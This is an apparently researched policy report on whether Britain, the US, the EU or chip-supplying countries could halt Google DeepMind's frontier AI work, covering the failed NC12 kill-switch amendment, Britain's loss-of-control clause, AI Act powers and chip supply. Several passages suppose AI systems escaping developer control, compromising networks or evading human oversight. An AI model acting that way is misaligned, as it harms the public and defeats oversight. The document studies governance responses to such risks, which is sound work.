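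Sobel argued in a Commons debate on 2 June that most people would be surprised to learn that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. He had in mind an AI-driven cyber attack and the development in British data centres of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

His amendment was called New Clause 12, or NC12. Its text, in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), has twelve subsections.

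| Subsections | What they would have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Let regulations give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres use or deploy, in an emergency |
| 2 | Defined an emergency and the other main terms |
| 3 | Made the minister report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House |
| 4 | Made data centre operators install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister, hold regular exercises and investigate before restarting |
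| 5–6 | Made it a crime to break those requirements, and allowed regulations that let officials close premises and turn systems off |
| 7–8 | Given operators written reasons for any such enforcement and a right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation |
| 9–10 | Made planning, licensing and other public authorities take account of official guidance on the power |
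| 11–12 | Made the minister report every six months on what might cause an emergency |

NC12 would not by itself have created a power to shut AI systems down. Its first subsection says that regulations "may" confer the power, so a later minister who disliked the idea could have chosen not to make them.

To find that there was an emergency, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The definition would have applied whether the AI system was acting on its own or under someone's control.

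NC12 was narrower than Sobel's description. He told MPs that ministers could act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong, but under NC12 a network must already have been compromised. The amendment also applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. If Google's staff lost control of an unreleased successor to Gemini 4, the model might not be covered, even if it was running at Waltham Cross and had started to break into other computers. Parliament could have fixed that by changing one definition, but as written, NC12 did not cover the period before release, when developers know least about a new model.

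The amendment mentions superintelligence only in its last subsection, as something the six-monthly reports would have to consider. ControlAI says the amendment "defines superintelligence" and might have been the first law to do so. This gives the definition too much credit, because the shutdown power does not depend on the term.

The fourth subsection of NC12 was probably its most useful part. Ministers can already make emergency regulations that close a data centre, but an official with a legal order may not know which machines to turn off, or how to do it without cutting off a hospital. Regular exercises would have exposed such problems in advance. The subsection explicitly included data centres used for training, so Google would have had to prepare even if it used Waltham Cross only for experiments.

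MPs debated NC12 on 16 June along with many other proposed changes, and it did not become part of the Bill. That day the Commons sided with the government, by 255 votes to 77, in rejecting a much milder clause that would only have made ministers publish a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

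### The refusal in September

Peers revived the idea in the House of Lords. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 7 September that they were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. For a few days, ministers seemed as if they might offer something similar. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

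Restricting access is a milder step than shutting a system down. The US order in June restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic kept the weights. A similar British order might have required Google to block British users from a particular Gemini model, which Google could do from California. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not include a power to restrict access in the plans he gave Parliament in October.

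The Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch in September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". It argued that companies build and run the most advanced systems in other countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecast *AI 2027*, made a similar point. If a model in an American data centre escaped its developer's control, a minister could not stop it by closing every data centre in Britain.

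The supporters of a switch wanted a safeguard, which can be worth having even if it wouldn't work in every case. Sobel was worried partly about an AI system taking over British data centres. British officials would be able to reach those computers even if the developer had trained the model abroad. Turning the computers off would not destroy the model, but it could end an attack that depended on them, or at least give hospitals and power companies time to recover.

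The government's objection is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to stop the development of dangerous AI. It is quite a weak argument against a switch for emergencies inside Britain, because governments routinely prepare for local damage from dangers they cannot stop at the source.

The government may also have declined the power because Part 4 of the Bill and existing emergency law already cover some of the same situations. A shutdown switch might also worry investors, who would have to install equipment that let a minister turn off their expensive data centres. Ministers have courted these investors, and secured Google's £5 billion programme in Britain. There is no public evidence of how much either reason mattered.

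### Is a company with its headquarters in London different?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are mostly built outside the UK. Google DeepMind's work is harder to place, because people in London help design and test its models, and British officials could reach them without anyone else's help.

But Sobel's amendment covered data centres and left out researchers, and Google has little computing in Britain. If ministers had used it against Google's data centre in Waltham Cross, the researchers in King's Cross could have kept working by connecting to data centres in Iowa and Oklahoma.

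A power better suited to Google DeepMind would ban anyone in Britain from training, testing or operating a specified model, including on computers abroad. The government could already impose such a ban through emergency regulations in a real emergency. A permanent law could allow one earlier, when officials had good evidence of danger but nothing had yet gone wrong. Work in Mountain View could continue, so Parliament would have to decide whether delaying Gemini by some months was worthwhile, a question that the location of Google's computers would not settle.

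None of the proposed amendments that drew attention in 2026 took this form. Both campaigners and ministers argued mainly about buildings and machines, which suited the government because its best argument was that most of the important machines were abroad.

### What ministers proposed instead

The first alternative came in August, when *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government was considering a power to ban essential services from buying from risky vendors. That month, Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, also tabled changes to the Bill's national security powers. Her new wording, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), describes these powers as directions for circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests".

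If ministers decided that Gemini was unsafe, they might be able to stop power companies and hospitals from buying it. Google would lose some customers but carry on training Gemini. Ministers did something similar in 2020, when they told phone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Huawei lost British business but carried on making the equipment.

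The second alternative dealt more directly with AI. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to use the Bill to protect essential services against AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister gave the reporting of near misses as one example of what might change. He also announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm.

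The government tabled its clause a week later, on 19 October. It concerns AI agents that escape control in organisations the Bill regulates, and it lets ministers make regulations later that could include powers of inspection. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as understanding how AI incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry before making the detailed rules.

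MPs had considered a simpler version of this idea in June. An amendment would have required the national cyber incident team to share technical information with the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours whenever an incident materially involved machine learning. The October clause could go further by letting inspectors look for information that a company had not volunteered.

Inspection would help a government that wanted a halt, because officials might learn whether Google has TPUs at Waltham Cross, which Gemini models run there and who can turn them off. They would still need another law to order Google to turn anything off. Like the kill switch, the clause would be of little use against data centres abroad.

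| Proposal | Waltham Cross | London researchers | Training in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12, which failed | Shutdown in an emergency | No | No |
| National security directions | Could require Google to deal with a threat to its systems | No | No |
| Ban on risky suppliers | No | No | No, but could reduce Gemini's British sales |
| October clause | Possible inspection under later rules | Only if the rules extend to developers | No power to stop it |

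### Does the October clause apply worldwide?

Smith (2026) gives a much more dramatic account of the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the British opinion website UnHerd. She claims that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". She says officials could inspect the companies, test their systems, make them test their own models, and punish those that refused.

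Smith's argument depends on the Bill's category of critical suppliers. If a British energy company built an important control system on Gemini, a regulator might designate Google as a critical supplier, and the Bill would then cover Google as well as the energy company. She thinks the same could happen to the developer of a model whose weights anyone can download.

The government's factsheet describes a much narrower measure for operators that the Bill already regulates. But a factsheet doesn't limit what a statute means, and a future minister could make broader regulations than current ministers intend, so Smith is right to look at what the wording would permit. Her complaint about the timing is also reasonable, because the government produced the clause a week before what she expected to be the only serious debate on it.

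The power is weaker than "anywhere in the world" suggests. Ministers would have to make the regulations, and a regulator would have to show that a foreign developer had an important enough connection to an essential service in Britain. Even then, a company with no staff or property in Britain could refuse to let officials in, and they would have few ways to punish it.

Google could not ignore them so easily, since it has offices, a data centre and thousands of employees in the country. It is already regulated as a cloud provider, so Smith's dispute with the factsheet matters less for Google than for a smaller foreign developer. Even on her reading, ministers would gain powers to inspect, test and penalise, but she does not suggest they could stop a training run.

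### Where the Bill stands

The Bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made its own changes. Business Quarter reported that the Lords would consider those changes on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the text before the Bill can go to the king for formal approval.

The October clause will probably survive, because the government proposed it and has a majority in the Commons. A kill switch is very unlikely to return at this stage, when the Houses normally discuss only the points they still disagree on, so campaigners would need another bill to introduce one. Even if the Bill becomes law before Christmas, the inspection powers will have to wait for consultation and regulations.

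### Testing by invitation

For now, Britain's closest contact with Google's frontier models is through the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists. Narayan said in October that the institute's scientists were evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had decided not to release to the public for the time being. The scientists look for dangerous abilities and test whether a model's safeguards work.

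The institute relies on developers to give it access, because it has no legal power to demand a model before release or to block the release. If its scientists found that Argon could help someone attack a power grid, they could warn Google and ministers, but Google would decide what to do. Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. This was only advice, though a company might hesitate to ignore it after the government's own scientists had found a serious problem.

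Parliament has already had reason to doubt voluntary promises. In August 2025, sixty parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no regulator was responsible for settling the dispute.

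The government and Google DeepMind announced a partnership in December 2025. Google DeepMind agreed to open an automated laboratory in Britain for research on new materials and to give British scientists early access to some of its AI tools. It also expanded its work with the AI Security Institute, including research on how to monitor a model's reasoning. The agreement is voluntary. It gives officials contacts at the company and a better understanding of its models, but no right to stop the models.

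The partnership also gives ministers something to lose, because a government that ordered Google to halt would be acting against the company that was building its laboratory and helping its safety institute. Google also has reasons to keep the relationship friendly, including its public sector customers and its plans for King's Cross, so it might agree to delay a release if British testers found a specific danger. But nothing in the partnership suggests that Google would stop training because a minister asked.

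### Britain's dependence on American models

Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked to "retain" the institute's access to models before release. They had talked to the companies and the US government, at a meeting of AI developers that the king hosted in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Ministers evidently thought they could lose that access, and that the US government had some influence over it.

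They had good reason to worry, because the US government's June order against Anthropic had made no exception for allies. Four days later, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, raised the order in the debate on the Cyber Bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records her asking how ministers would protect the government's digital plans from decisions made by a foreign company or state. Her main concern was cloud computing, where the American companies Amazon and Microsoft have 70–80% of the British public market.

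Smith argues that this dependence is a reason not to regulate. Britain has no general-purpose frontier model of its own, and she cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Companies can delay a release for several reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence that British rules caused the delays. But ministers who believe the rules did cause them will be reluctant to give American developers another reason to launch elsewhere first.

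The government also needs these models to protect its own software. In two trials, officials used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 security flaws in software belonging to 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. Attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws. If a minister cut Britain off from the best American systems, attackers abroad would still have their models, and government software would be harder to protect.

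Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the prime minister has an AI taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, meant to deal with both the risks and the economic opportunities. So far the government has concentrated on finding out what the models can do and protecting Britain from their misuse, and has not asked Google to stop developing them.

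## Could the European Union or any other government stop it?

The European Union has an explicit legal power to take a frontier AI model off the market, which Britain and the United States lack. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, used it against Gemini, Google would lose European customers but could continue training in America. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could reduce Google's supply of new TPUs, its AI chips, because making them depends on factories, machines or materials from all four. Google could still use the TPUs it already has.

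### What the Commission can demand

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets special duties for developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning one powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Google's leading Gemini models almost certainly exceed that.

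The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets them request access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code, so they would not have to rely on Google's test results.

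The strongest measures are in the European Commission's *Article 93*. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce the risk. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's supply in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. The difference is small for Gemini because it runs mostly on Google's own machines, but it matters for customers who keep Google's servers on their premises.

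Although the article uses the word "request", refusing could lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% is more than $10 billion. Google could challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but filing a case would not automatically suspend the decision.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. On 24 July, the EU published a law amending the timetable, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. That law postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. It did not change the August date for general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

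The amending law also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The Gemini app appears to fit that description, so Google would deal with one office in Brussels, rather than 27 national regulators, on most questions under the Act.

Google has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the decision on 30 July 2025 and warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and would use its formal powers if those failed. That is a sensible way to improve a company's safety tests,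 but it could be slow in an emergency.

### Why training in America could continue

The Act governs what companies supply or use in the EU. It "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The Act's preamble extends this exclusion to research on commercial products, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Google can therefore train a successor to Gemini 4 in Oklahoma without the Commission's permission.

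The Commission gets some information before release, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that companies that sign the code also promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. As written, this is stricter than Google's own Frontier Safety Framework, which lets development continue without approved safeguards. But Google decides what is acceptable, and it might avoid these duties for a model it never intended to offer in Europe.

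It is less clear whether the Act covers a finished model that Google uses only inside the company. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks it often does. The preamble says that a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model is most useful for automating research once it is part of a larger system with tools and access to computers.

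He also points to a clause that covers foreign developers if people in the EU use their systems' output. If an unreleased Gemini model in California designed a better training method and Google DeepMind's Paris staff adopted it, the Act might apply to that model.

Google could reasonably reply that the same part of the preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A court would have to decide whether research on the next Gemini is "essential" to a product. Google could also keep the system's output away from Paris. Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question.

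Even if he is right, Commission officials could not enter a data centre in Iowa. They might describe a pause in training as a measure to reduce risk and fine Google for refusing. Google would then weigh the fine and the loss of Gemini's European customers against falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but most of that came from advertising, and the AI Act would not let the Commission close Google's advertising business. Google would be unlikely to stop all frontier training to keep one product on sale in the EU.

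### How Bard came late to Europe

European rules have delayed a Google AI product before. Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. In May it expanded access to about 180 countries and territories, but not to the EU. That month it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned an EU launch in June.

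Silicon Republic reported in mid-June that the regulator had seen no data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to people's privacy, and that Bard would not launch in the EU that week. The regulator sent Google detailed questions, and Google paused the launch. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, after Google had given users more information and better controls. Google also agreed to review the service and report back after three months, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023).

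The regulator delayed Bard's European launch about a month past its planned date by asking questions, without a formal ban. This had no visible effect on development. Pichai had announced in May that Google was already training the first Gemini, and the training continued during the delay.

A privacy regulator can also act much faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it four weeks later. ChatGPT stayed available in other countries.

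Privacy law has caused more of these delays than the AI Act. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the source of the 11% and 7% figures that critics of regulation cite, and covers 375 model releases by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that its researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays in the EU to the General Data Protection Regulation and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the data end before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

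Google still launches some products late in Europe. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google kept Gemini Spark, which runs errands on the web, out of the EU, Switzerland and Britain without giving a reason. In December the feature, now called Gemini Tasks, expanded from six countries to 184 more markets, but it was still unavailable in Europe. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) quotes Google as saying it is working on a European launch. The AI Act cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU.

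### Who makes Google's chips

Google designs TPUs with partners and buys them from manufacturers. For the eighth generation, Broadcom, an American company, is responsible for designing the training chip, while Taiwan's MediaTek is understood to handle the serving chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*. Broadcom has agreed to develop and supply future generations, in a deal that also covers other components through 2031 (Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026)).

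The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both chips. It prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and it buys light-sensitive chemicals and other specialised materials from Japan. Each TPU also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the last main step, called advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins the processor and memory into one unit.

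| Country | What its government could withhold | When Google would probably notice | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished TPUs | Within weeks | Few others, if the order named Google |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | After manufacturers used up their stocks | Few others, if officials could track each shipment's use |
| Japan | Chemicals and other materials | After factories used up their stocks | Most buyers of advanced chips |
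| Netherlands | New machines, parts and repairs | Months for repairs, a year or more for new machines | Most buyers of advanced chips |

Taiwan could target Google most precisely, because it could refuse export permits for a single customer's chips. During a diplomatic dispute with South Africa in September 2025, it announced permit requirements for chips going there, but suspended the plan within days. The Netherlands and Japan tightened export licensing for chipmaking equipment in 2023, mainly to restrict China. But Dutch officials could not easily target Google alone, because TSMC uses the same ASML machines to make chips for Nvidia and Apple.

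Japan's dispute with South Korea is a useful precedent. In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The companies used their stocks and looked for other suppliers, and Japan began approving some shipments the following month. Korean chip production did not stop. But Japan never imposed a complete ban, so the case provides little evidence of how long factories could have kept running under one.

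Google is also reducing its dependence on TSMC. In June 2026 it was reportedly planning to have Samsung make some of its chips (Liu, 2026, *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners*). By August it was confirmed that a TPU would use packaging technology from Intel, an American company (Liu, 2026, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*). Intel may package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). This would weaken Taiwan's hold on packaging, but for now the processors Intel would package still come from TSMC.

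Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally. Their governments would be very reluctant to cut off a leading American company if Washington objected.

### How long a cut-off would take to matter

If Google could get no new AI chips from anyone, every training run would still continue on the first day. Chips already in transit might arrive for a few more weeks, and then Google would have to manage with what it had.

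*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts the useful life of a cluster of GPUs, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells, at four to five years. TPUs may last longer. Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, said in 2025 that the company still had seven- and eight-year-old TPUs in full use.

A rough calculation starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Google owned the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. The calculation assumes that a fifth of these chips wear out or become uneconomic each year, and that Google's total would have doubled every year without the cut-off.

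| Time after the cut-off | Google's remaining chips, in H100-equivalents | What it would otherwise have had |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 million | 5 million |
| 1 year | 4 million | 10 million |
| 2 years | 3 million | 20 million |
| 3 years | 2 million | 40 million |

Even after three years without new chips, Google could still provide DeepMind with the 1.58 million H100-equivalents it was using at the end of 2025, though this would take most of Google's remaining chips. DeepMind could keep training models of roughly the 2025 scale, and better methods would probably make them stronger. But Google could not keep up with competitors that were still buying chips. After two years it would have 15% of the computing it had expected, which might be too little to lead the field.

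Google could make up part of the loss by renting fewer chips to other companies. Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent 600,000 Ironwood TPUs through Google's cloud business and buy another 400,000. The rented chips equal about 1.4 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as DeepMind was using. Google would have to break or renegotiate contracts to get them back. It could also rent machines from companies that the cut-off did not cover.

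A short cut-off might have even less effect. Patel and colleagues thought in late 2025 that Google's main bottleneck was electricity, so some new chips might have had to wait for a data centre anyway. Chip supply has since tightened, though, and James reported that TSMC's advanced packaging was sold out through 2027.

### What other host countries could do

Countries with smaller Google DeepMind offices, such as France, Canada and Japan, could forbid certain work there, inspect the offices or, in an emergency, close them. None of these offices is known to be as important to Gemini as London or Mountain View, so Google could probably move most of the work to other offices.

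Countries with Google data centres could order the company to stop running Gemini there, cut off the electricity or seize the machines, if their laws allowed it. These measures would interrupt local services and perhaps some experiments, but probably not the training of a leading Gemini model.

Host governments obstruct new data centres more often than existing ones. In 2024 an environmental court in Chile partly reversed the permit for a data centre that Google planned in Santiago, over concerns about water and climate change. Google decided to redesign the project and apply again, while its older data centre nearby stayed open.

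## What if one government orders a halt and the other does not?

If only the United States ordered a halt, most of Google DeepMind's frontier work would stop. If only Britain ordered one, work in London would end, but Gemini's training would continue in America. Orders from both would stop the work more reliably than an American order alone, because London's researchers could not carry on for another employer in Britain. If one government forbade the work while the other demanded it, Google would probably obey the American government.

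These answers assume that each government issues the strongest valid order it realistically could. In Britain, that means emergency regulations followed by an Act of Parliament. In the United States, it means a new statute or an existing power that judges allow the president to use.

| Kind of stop | Britain alone | United States alone | Both | Conflicting orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing one training run | No | Yes | Yes | Only if Washington forbids the work |
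| Ending all frontier training | No | Yes, if the order covers Google's foreign sites | Yes, at Google | Only if Washington forbids the work |
| Withdrawing a model from users | In Britain only | Yes, except on some disconnected machines | Yes, except on disconnected machines in other countries | At least in the country that forbids it |
| Keeping existing weights from being used at all | No | No | Nearly, but some copies are in other countries | No |

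### Britain alone

Suppose ministers banned anyone in Britain from training, testing or operating Gemini models, even on computers abroad.

| Time | London | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Police close the offices, staff lose access to Google's computers, and any Gemini models at Waltham Cross go offline | Training and serving continue |
| First month | Ministers renew the regulations or Parliament replaces them with an Act | Staff in California take over London's share of Gemini and find out what they don't understand |
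| First year | Many researchers have changed jobs or left the country | The next model is probably some months late |

Ministers could make the regulations within hours, which is fast enough, but they would have legal authority only in a real emergency or after Parliament had passed the Act. The order would cover the London staff but very little of Google's computing. The company could continue the work in California, so the order would achieve none of the four kinds of stop for Gemini as a whole. If the order also covered serving, Google would have to withdraw Gemini from British users.

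The ban might do more if the dangerous work was an experiment that only a London team was running. Closing the office could end that experiment on the first day, and Google might take months to repeat it elsewhere. But ministers would need to know about the experiment in advance, and Google has no general duty to tell them.

### Could the staff and projects move?

If Britain banned frontier work, most of Google DeepMind's London researchers could lawfully take jobs in another country. The main legal obstacle would be that country's immigration rules, so the US government would largely decide how quickly Google could rebuild the London team in California. It could speed up visas if it wanted the researchers, or refuse visas if it shared Britain's fears.

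Projects would move more easily than people, because staff in Mountain View already use the same code and machines as staff in London. The British order could ban the export of material held only in London, but there is probably little of it.

Parliament could try to extend a halt to researchers who move abroad. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime for British nationals to develop chemical weapons anywhere in the world, and an AI law could use the same wording. Such a law would not apply to the many London researchers who are not British. British researchers in California would risk prosecution mainly if they came home, and ministers might find it hard to justify imprisoning an engineer for work that was legal where she did it.

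The Netherlands has tried to keep a company's work from leaving the country. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law for the first time. His order forbade any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). He feared that the chief executive was improperly moving technology and money abroad. China responded with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites, which cut the supply of chips to European carmakers. The Dutch government (2025) suspended the order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow chip exports again.

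A British minister could ask Parliament for a similar power to freeze DeepMind's assets and staffing. That would suit a government that wanted to keep the work in Britain, but it would be odd to combine it with an order to stop the work. The Dutch minister was also protecting a manufacturer's ability to supply Europe with chips, which depends on factories and equipment as well as knowledge. The most valuable thing in DeepMind's London office is its staff's knowledge, which they would take with them if they left.

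China has shown that a government can still have power over a company that has left. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, and Meta bought it that December. The Chinese government blocked the purchase on national security grounds. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Meta had shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems. In August Meta was set to undo the purchase completely, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

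The comparison with Google DeepMind is weak because China blocked a new purchase, whereas Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. China also did not stop Manus from working. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that the company would run its business independently again.

Relocation therefore limits what a British halt can achieve, and more so the longer the halt lasts. Most people would have little reason to move during a ban of a few weeks, but a year-long ban would send some of the best researchers to California, where they would work on the same models outside British law. Ministers would have to weigh the delay to Gemini against the permanent loss of researchers Britain might later want for safety research.

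### How Washington might react to a British order

Britain's dispute with Apple over encrypted backups is the best recent guide. The Home office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. This was apparently how it complied with the notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

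The American government objected strongly. Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In July a British official told the Financial Times that the vice-president was very annoyed and that the Home Office would "have to back down". On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data.

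The following month the Home Office reportedly issued a new order. It covered only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). Two senior British figures said that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order, according to the judgment in Apple's legal challenge (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

The dispute continues. Apple's first case ended when circumstances changed, and Apple began another in July 2026. On 19 November the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, something ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice was lawful, and expect to hear that argument in the first half of 2027. Two days after the judgment, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical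 capability notice* (2026).

Britain met far more resistance when its demand affected Americans than when it affected only people in Britain. If the same is true of AI, the US government might tolerate an order that closed Google DeepMind's London office but would fight one that applied to Google's operations in Oklahoma. Google could also respond as Apple did, by giving up the part of its business that Britain controlled and leaving the rest unchanged.

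In the Apple case, the Home Office wanted the company to keep a capability, and American politicians objected mainly on privacy grounds. A halt would not raise that objection, but it would weaken an American company in the race with China, which Trump cares about at least as much as privacy. The British government also could not keep a halt secret, because several thousand people would notice immediately.

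### The United States alone

If Congress passed a law that let officials stop Google's frontier training, and they used it, Google would save the state of its training runs and pause them. If the order also barred the company from sharing weights, code or computing power with its foreign offices, DeepMind's researchers in London would lose access to most of what they work on within hours.

During the first month, Google would probably ask a judge to suspend the order. It might also consider training in the data centres it owns outside America, which have between 280,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents on the rough estimates given earlier. An order limited to American soil would allow this, but officials could prevent it by addressing the order to Google itself. Although they could not inspect a data centre in Finland, they could prosecute executives in California who approved a secret training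 run.

After a year, Google would have fallen far behind any rival still training models. Some of its researchers would have left, including many in London. If the order covered only Google, they could work on frontier AI at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the government would have stopped one company without slowing the field much.

If a new statute backed it, this order would have legal authority, cover the right activity and take effect within hours. If the order also covered Google's foreign sites, Google could hardly continue elsewhere. The United States could therefore pause individual training runs, end all of Google's frontier training or make Google withdraw Gemini worldwide. It could not be sure of stopping all use of Gemini, because some copies of the weights are on customers' disconnected machines in other countries.

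### What would remain in London

London would have skilled researchers but very little computing power. On the middle estimate used earlier, Google has about 33,000 H100-equivalents in Britain, around 2% of what Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. That would match about eight of the v5p pods that trained Gemini 2.5, so a British team might in theory repeat a run from that generation. On the low estimate, the team would have little more than one pod.

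Google would also have to let the team use the machines, which it manages remotely and could lock under an American order. British officials could seize the building, but there might be nobody in the country who could start the system. Isambard-AI, the government's supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 standard. Scientists already use it for other research, and the DeepMind staff would have to adapt software they wrote for TPUs to run on it.

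Money would be a problem within weeks. Other Alphabet companies pay the staff, who cost about £1 billion in 2024. The £212 million that British tax authorities owed DeepMind Technologies Limited at the end of that year would have covered about two and a half months of that cost. The Treasury could find £1 billion a year if ministers thought the work vital, but a competitive supply of chips would cost many times more. Washington could also refuse to license exports of the best chips for sale, which are American designs.

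The researchers would probably have no usable copy of the weights for the best Gemini models, because Google encrypts its stored data and could keep the keys abroad. They could start with Gemma or a Chinese model whose weights are public. They could do good research that way and perhaps build a useful British model, but they would not be continuing work on Gemini.

### Could Britain forbid Google to obey?

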